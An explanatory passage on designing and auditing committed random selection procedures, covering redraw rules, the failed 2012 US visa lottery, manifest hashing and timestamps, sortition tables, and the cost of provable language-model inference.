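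| New seed, without the rejected plan | 49% | Only the odds |
| New seed, with the rejected plan back in | 44% | Only the odds |
| Fixed default | 25% | The default replaces the winner |
| Nobody | 25% | Nothing replaces the winner |

The first two rows are equal because P5 can win under either rule by coming first or second. But with a drawn list, the operator can see whether P5 is second, so they need to find fault with the winner in only 24 per cent of draws, and P5 then wins every time. With a new seed, they would have to reject every winner except P5, in 75 per cent of draws, and P5 would win only about a third of the redraws. That would be much harder to do repeatedly for an operator who needs a plausible pretext each time.

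The new seed has to come from a beacon value published after the rejection is on record. If the manifest names a reserve value for a fixed date and the rejection comes after that date, the operator can know the replacement before rejecting the original draw, just as with a list. Thomson's worry about delay applies to public lotteries, which may be days away. With a beacon such as drand, a new draw could follow within the hour.

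With a default, the operator can't get P5 by rejecting the winner, but can get the default. If the default is the plan already in use, an operator who prefers to change nothing can always reject the winner and keep it. The default should therefore have passed the same verifier, and the power to reject should belong to somebody who doesn't benefit from a rejection. Choosing nobody has a similar problem if the operator would welcome a delay. The operator could also run a "new" selection with the same candidates a month later, which the manifest should define as a redraw.

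Under any of these rules, a person who can veto a dangerous plan can also block one they simply dislike, at least for one draw. The best safeguard is to require evidence that outsiders can check, such as a replayable counterexample showing that the plan violates the committed specification. Hazards outside the specification, like the blocked fire exit, need human judgement, preferably from a panel that the manifest names in advance.

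A sensible arrangement would use the drawn list for purely mechanical disqualifications, a new seed for flaws that anyone can confirm, and the default for cases that depend on judgement. People would then gain the least from the grounds that are easiest to abuse. The manifest should also cap the number of new draws and apply the default if the last one is also rejected.

If the operator ran the committed program on the wrong input, they can rerun it on the right input with the same seed. This doesn't need a replacement rule because there is only one correct result. Eastlake requires a deadline for complaints about such errors and suggests about a week. If the committed program is faulty, there may be several reasonable repairs, and an operator who knows the seed can see who wins under each. The operator should therefore publish the repaired program before drawing again with a new seed.

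### The visa lottery that did not randomize

The US visa lottery for fiscal year 2012 had a fault of the second kind. According to the State Department's *DV 2012 Selected Entrants*, the lottery received about 14.8 million entries, covering 19.7 million people including family members. About 100,000 winners would be allowed to apply for 50,000 visas.

The results went online on 1 May 2011. Within days, people on internet forums noticed that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period. The department closed the website on 5 May and cancelled the results, but 22,316 people had already read they had won. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave these details in *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the first ruling in the lawsuit that followed. Some of the winners had quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too.

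The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces the failure to a new program. The department had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years, then asked a contractor for a replacement. The same company developed, tested and installed it. The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but not that the selection was random.

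The regulations required the computer to number the entries, shuffle the numbers and select winners in the shuffled order. But the program "didn't randomize", as the D.C. Circuit wrote in its appeal ruling, *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). The program took the entries in the order the database had stored them, so 98 per cent of the winners came from the first two days. The rest were later entries that the database had stored in gaps on its hard drives.

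The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) announced a new draw from the original entries. A group of the first winners sued, arguing among other things that no rule expressly allowed the department to cancel a lottery. They estimated their chance of winning again at about two-thirds of 1%. The district court dismissed the case on 14 July 2011. The department published the new results the next day, and most of the plaintiffs had lost. A year later, the appeals court agreed that the department had acted reasonably. It added that taking visas away from the second set of winners would be at least as unfair to them as the cancellation had been to the first.

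This redraw was easier to justify than most. A written rule required a shuffle, anyone could see from the dates that there hadn't been one, and the reason for cancelling had nothing to do with who the winners were. Even so, because there was no exception rule, 22,000 people ended up arguing in court about whether they had won.

Outsiders also had to take the second draw on trust. Since nobody could replay the department's software, officials could have drawn ten times in July and published the result they liked best. Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that would prevent this by making the random choices binding. The seed would combine numbers from a public ceremony, a value the department had published before any applications came in, and data from each application. A zero-knowledge proof would then show, without revealing who had applied, that the committed program had produced the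 announced winners from the committed applications.

But the department could have produced that proof for the faulty program too, since a program that ignores its seed and takes the earliest entries gives the same answer every time. Kroll and colleagues leave it to an oversight body to check that the code does what the law requires. In this case, running the program with two different seeds would have revealed the fault, because the winners would have been the same both times. If nobody had run this test before the draw, the department would have been committed to a program that broke the law, and would still have needed a rule for when to cancel the result and who decides.

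## Writing the commitment and checking that it was followed

The rules for vetoes and redraws belong in the manifest along with everything else that affects the result. For the warehouse draw, a complete manifest could look like this:

| Element | What the operator commits | Choice it closes after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Hashes of the eight plan files, numbered P1 to P8, and of the robots' control software | Editing, adding or copying a plan |
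| Verifier | Hash of the whole software image, with solver and libraries; solver seed 1; 600 seconds per plan on a named type of machine; a timeout or "unknown" excludes the plan | Giving P6 another 300 seconds |
| Certificates | Hashes of the checker and of the certificates for P1, P2, P3, P5 and P7 | Choosing between reruns that disagree |
| Safety specification | Hash of the formal text, its imports and the world model; limit of 1/1000 per eight-hour shift; a bound equal to the limit passes; the formal text overrides any description | Tightening the limit to 0.8 or shortening the shift |
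| Weights | 10, 30, 20, 25 and 15; hash of the data and program that produced them | Lowering P1's weight to 8 |
| Order and ties | P1, P2, P3, P5, P7; of two identical files, the lower number stays | Listing the plans by certified bound |
| Seed-to-choice mapping | Slot = whole part of seed × 100 / 1000, in whole-number arithmetic, counting from slot 0; hash of the program; test vectors | Using the remainder, or rounding |
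| Seed source | Draw "warehouse-1": three digits, hundreds first, from a lottery machine at a named place at noon on 1 March 2027; if the machine fails, noon the next day | Reading the digits backwards, or waiting for other ones |
| Exceptions | A counterexample that anyone can replay removes the winner and leads to a new draw, at most twice; a named panel can stop a plan for any other hazard, and the current plan then stays in use | Rejecting a winner to get a different one |

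An outsider who has the manifest, the files and the digits 5, 9 and 5 can work out that P3 wins without asking the operator anything.

The operator can't fill in every row at once, because the certificates and final weights don't exist until the candidates have been submitted. The simplest solution is to publish the specification, the verifier settings and the exceptions first, as a separate document, and include its hash in the final manifest.

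If the candidates are language models, the commitment has to cover more than a hash of the weights. Lim and Yong's software publishes hashes of a model's main weights and scaling factors. They write that a register of models would also have to fix details such as the remaining parameters, the version of the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing each token and the version of the program that runs the model. For commercial services, Song adds hidden system prompts and the rules for ending an answer.

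### One set of bytes, one meaning

Two people who write down the same manifest will get unrelated hashes if one lists the weights before the order or uses a text editor that ends each line with an extra character. Canonical serialization prevents this with rules that fix the order of fields and the way numbers and text are written, so that every manifest has exactly one form as bytes.

A loose format can also let one hash stand for two procedures. In JSON, a common text format for data, an operator can enter the collision limit twice:

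```
{ "limit": "1.0", "limit": "1.2" }
```

When a file repeats a field, many programs keep the last value, some keep the first, and some reject the file. Suppose the committed file lists the limit as both 1.0 and 1.2. With the seed 595, P3 wins if the program uses 1.0 and P4 wins if it uses 1.2, and the operator could point to the same file in either case. The format should therefore forbid repeated fields and fields that the rules don't mention. Karamuk and colleagues also put a short label in front of everything they hash to mark its purpose, so nobody can pass off the hash of one kind of object as the hash of another.

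Test vectors should include files that a correct program must reject. Lim and Yong ran seven such tests on their verifier, including removing a proof, altering the list of commitments, changing the sampling policy and supplying the wrong beacon value. The verifier rejected all seven. For the warehouse, suitable bad files would be the double limit above, a manifest without an exceptions row, and a certificate that lists P4 as within the limit.

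### One hash or several

Hashing each element separately is risky because an operator can recombine different versions. Suppose the operator publishes one hash each for the verifier, the specification, the weights, the order and the mapping, then publishes a hash of a revised version of each a week later. All ten hashes predate the draw, so unless the operator clearly withdrew the first versions, they can pick either version of each element. That gives them 32 procedures to choose from, whereas two versions of a single manifest covering all five elements would give them only two.

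The operator can publish a single hash and still reveal the rows separately. To do this, the operator hashes each of the nine rows with a separate secret, puts the nine results in order, and publishes a hash of that list. To open only the weights, the operator shows that row, its secret and the other eight hashes, and anyone can recompute the published hash. Each row's hash should include the row's position so that the operator can't move a file to another row, a precaution Song takes with the intermediate results of a model's computation. The list should also include its own length, as it does in Karamuk and colleagues' NoCherry protocol.

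### Proving the date

A date written in the manifest doesn't prove when the operator finished it, because the operator can type any date. Including a newspaper headline or a recent beacon value shows only that the operator finished the manifest after the headline or value was published, but outsiders need to know that the operator finished it before the draw.

Printing the hash in a newspaper shows that the commitment was made before the draw. So do signed receipts from NoCherry's servers. The servers also enforce the rule of one commitment per name, and they reject any commitment that arrives less than a second before the deciding beacon value is due. The signature proves that the server issued the receipt, but not that its clock was right or its owner honest. Demanding receipts from several servers guards against both problems, because one server with an accurate clock and an honest owner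 is enough.

Lim and Yong point out a related mistake. A timestamp on the beacon value shows when the seed appeared, not when the commitment became binding.

None of this takes much computing. Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds and checked a receipt in less than a quarter of a second. The check works offline, so receipts can still be checked after the servers shut down. If an AI lottery leaves several days between the commitment and the draw, a one-minute clock error makes no difference.

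### Recipe or finished table

The manifest above mainly fixes the rules and inputs from which people compute the result after the draw. The operator can instead compute the choice for every possible seed before the draw and commit the finished table. In the warehouse example, this table has 1,000 rows, numbered 000 to 999, with P1 in the first hundred, P2 in the next three hundred, and so on. Row 595 contains P3.

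Organisers of citizens' assemblies have used tables like this. They invite thousands of people and choose a panel at random from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. The fairest algorithms work out a probability for each possible panel and then pick one inside a computer, so observers can't tell whether a particular volunteer had any chance. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), study a more open method. The organisers publish an anonymised list of 1,000 numbered panels, some of which may be duplicates, and draw three digits from lottery machines. A volunteer who counts 40 panels that include them knows they have a 4 per cent chance. Organisers in Michigan chose an assembly this way in 2020.

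Once a table is on record, nobody can change the winner by arguing about time limits, collision limits or rounding, because the draw only picks a row. Suppliers can also catch mistakes before the draw. If P3's supplier finds P3 on 190 rows instead of 200, it can complain before anyone knows whom the correction will help.

The table alone doesn't show why P6 is missing or where P5's weight of 25 came from. The operator should commit the recipe as well and leave outsiders enough time to rebuild the table from it before the draw. Any correction after the draw would favour a known plan, so if somebody finds a discrepancy only then, the table should stand unless an exception covers it.

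Converting odds into a table can distort them, because a table with m rows can only give probabilities in steps of 1/m. The warehouse weights fit these steps exactly. For assemblies, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that the conversion could make volunteers' chances considerably less equal. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the chances never need to change by more than a small amount, and in 11 real cases they found tables that left every volunteer's chance almost unchanged.

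A cruder method fills each row with a separate random draw from the intended odds. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), with 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 rows, the probability is at least 99 per cent that every volunteer's chance of selection is within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so 1,000 rows would allow deviations of about 8 points.

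If the operator fills the rows honestly, drawing one at random preserves the original odds overall. But an operator who fills them in private can keep refilling them until a favourite appears. Suppose there are a million equally weighted candidates and 1,000 rows. The favourite should have a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, but guaranteeing it a row raises that to one in a thousand. To prevent this, the operator should use a fixed rounding rule or fill the rows from an earlier public seed.

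Some procedures can't produce a table in advance. Suppose an operator receives a thousand plans, each takes a week to verify, and about half would pass. Verifying them all would take a thousand machine-weeks. The operator could instead draw a random order and verify the plans in that order until one passes. This takes two weeks on average and gives every safe plan the same chance of being chosen as if all the plans had been verified before the draw.

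The drawback is that whoever runs the verifier knows that the plan they are checking will win if it passes. Deciding to run the solver for another hour then helps or harms one known plan. The recipe has to specify the verifier, its settings and the search effort completely, because nobody could have filed certificates before the draw.

A table is also impossible if the seed helps create the candidates, as when a language model uses random numbers to write a plan, or if a policy makes a new draw in every situation. A table can still handle a long seed by listing ranges of seeds.

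### Keeping the manifest secret

Kroll and colleagues give several reasons an authority may want to keep its rules secret. Tax cheats could use them to avoid an audit, a lender's rules may be trade secrets, and the data may be private. An AI developer may similarly want to protect a model's weights. An operator may also worry that suppliers who know every detail of the specification will tune their plans to exploit its gaps.

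It is often enough for the operator to publish only the commitment before the draw and reveal the manifest afterwards. Outsiders then can't find mistakes in the manifest while they are still easy to fix, although an auditor who reads it early in confidence can partly make up for that.

When some of the contents must stay secret permanently, Kroll and colleagues propose committing to the policy, the inputs and the outcome, and linking the three with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof establishes a statement of this form:

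```
The published commitments contain a policy, an input and an outcome
such that     outcome = policy( input, seed )
```

In the warehouse, P6's supplier could get the secret for its own plan's commitment and check that the operator had entered the right file. The proof would then show that the same hidden verifier excluded P6 and judged the other plans.

The proof would still be valid if the hidden policy were flawed, like the visa lottery's program. For example, the policy could have a line that excludes everything from one supplier. Kroll and colleagues suggest also proving particular properties of a policy, such as that it ignores race when deciding on loans. A lottery operator could likewise prove that the verifier never reads the supplier's name. Such proofs work only for kinds of bias that somebody has thought of.

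### What the proofs cost

Proving what an AI model did takes much more computation than proving the arithmetic of a lottery. This matters if a model writes the candidates, scores them or judges their safety. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text.

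| System | Model | What it proves | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | A request of 1,024 tokens | about 9 s | 19 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| Lim and Yong, full proof | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | At most 8 tokens | 1,256 s | 27 MB | 18 s |
| Lim and Yong, sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 chunks, at most 8 tokens | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | 46 s |

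These overheads are too high for a company that answers millions of requests a day, but an AI lottery happens once. Zhang's comparison of judge prompts needed 2,400 gradings per prompt. At 1,000 tokens per grading and Solberg's rate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving all the gradings for one prompt would cost about 38 dollars.

Of the systems in the table, only FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. But Sable proves a whole reply, including its random choices. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token and doesn't cover random sampling. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code match.

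All the systems in the table prove outputs from a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which behaves somewhat differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original 86 per cent of the time, and Lim and Yong's version of TinyLlama does so 85 per cent of the time. Their first version of TinyLlama kept too few digits and produced nonsense, and a proof would still have certified that nonsense as the model's output. An operator who wants proofs should therefore name the whole-number version in the manifest and use it for grading.

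Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by proving samples of the original computation, with an allowance for rounding. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computational work in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

Sampling can catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, which is Song's aim. It suits a lottery poorly, because an operator could run the full judge honestly and then change one word of its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the system protects against. Lim and Yong's sampled proof for Llama 2 has a similar weakness, since it would catch a single false chunk less than 2 per cent of the time.

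### Running it again

Instead of relying on proofs, outsiders could repeat the computation and compare the results. This works well for the warehouse arithmetic and for checking certificates, but less well for AI models. Lim and Yong set up the same small language model ten times, ran it three times on the same input in each set-up, and compared the second and third outputs with the first. Four of the 20 comparisons did not match token for token. The fingerprints of the weights and settings agreed in all ten set-ups, and Lim and Yong attribute the differences in output to the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Solberg notes that results can also change with the number of requests a computer handles together, and that one changed token changes all the later ones.

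With only twenty comparisons, the true share of matches could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. If it is 80 per cent and mismatches are independent, an honest rerun of twenty assessments would reproduce all twenty texts only about 1 per cent of the time. The verdicts would probably match more often than the wording. But an outsider who found a different verdict couldn't tell whether the operator had cheated or the GPU had rounded differently, and a cheating operator could claim it was rounding.

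The finished table removes much of this problem because the verdicts are on record before the draw. A mismatch can still cast doubt on a verdict, but the operator can't have picked that verdict to suit the seed.

Reruns are also impossible for outsiders who don't have the model. Song points out that customers of a commercial service lack the weights, the hidden prompts and the random numbers. Some chips can sign a statement about which program they ran, but people then have to trust the chip maker's keys and software instead of the operator.

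### The check that nobody ran

A standard can be open to checking and still go unchecked, as the Brainpool curves show. The consortium's 2005 standard promised data that anyone could use to verify that the curves came from its published procedure. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) wrote a program that follows the procedure and found a mismatch that had apparently gone unnoticed for years. The program produces the standard 512-bit curve but none of the smaller ones.

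A different procedure, which does produce all the curves, appeared later in an internet standards document. The first two drafts of that document, from 2007 and early 2008, contained no procedure, and the authors added one after the programmer Hal Finney asked for it. The new procedure is written in such a different style that readers could easily miss the change in content. By September 2015, the consortium had neither corrected the original standard nor mentioned the discrepancy on its web pages.

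The 256-bit curve also contained a visible clue. Its two coefficients are supposed to look random, but the last 24 digits of the first are the same as the first 24 digits of the second, as Bernstein and Lange pointed out in 2013. The BADA55 Research Team blames both faults on Brainpool's complicated way of choosing what to hash, and doesn't accuse anyone of sabotage. A single test vector, computed from the written procedure by someone who hadn't seen the curves, would have exposed the discrepancy before publication.

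A lottery operator can make checking more likely by publishing a short checking program, paying at least two outside groups to write their own, and making the result final only after they report. Suppliers have their own reasons to look, especially those whose plans lost. Between them, the checkers need to cover the following:

1. The receipts predate the seed, and only one manifest exists under the name of the draw.
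2. The plan files, the specification and the programs match their hashes.
3. The certificates pass the committed checker, and the recipe produces the published table.
4. The announced seed is the one that the named source produced.
5. That seed's row contains the announced winner.
6. The operator actually deploys the winner.

The last check is easy in the warehouse, where an inspector can hash the file on the robots. It is much harder for a model behind an online service. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that a company is serving the model the evaluator tested. A proof system such as FlashProve would be useful here even if the lottery didn't need one, because it could tie later responses to the hash in the first row of the manifest.

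### Bias that comes before the commitment

A draw can pass all six checks and still be unfair, because an operator can design a biased procedure and then follow it exactly. A crude bias, such as giving 75 of the 100 slots to P5, is obvious in a public manifest, but a bias in the world model is harder to spot. Suppose the operator assumes, without good evidence, that people often walk in the aisles that P2 and P3 use. Both plans then exceed the collision limit, the total weight falls to 50, and P5's chance doubles from 25 to 50 per cent.

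The operator can also leave out a rival's plan. Karamuk and colleagues say that their protocol covers only committed items and cannot show that the list is complete. They compare this to election audits, where a separate inquiry has to establish that all the ballots are there. In a lottery, the operator could give every supplier a signed receipt on submission, so that a supplier whose plan is missing from the manifest can prove the omission before the draw.

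Only people who examine the design itself can find the other kinds of bias, and they should examine it before the candidates arrive. Warehouse workers may know which aisles people really use. Safety engineers from outside the company can question the world model, and rival suppliers will be keen to find anything that puts them at a disadvantage. A regulator could review the whole design or appoint the reviewers, which is better than letting the operator choose them.

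Reviewers should run the program on invented plans as well as read it, because Kroll and colleagues warn that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its source code. They could, for example, swap the names of two suppliers and see whether any verdict or weight changes. They can also change one assumption of the world model at a time and see which plans gain. The operator should answer the reviewers' objections in writing and include the hash of the full exchange in the manifest, so that nobody can later claim that a known problem came as a surprise.
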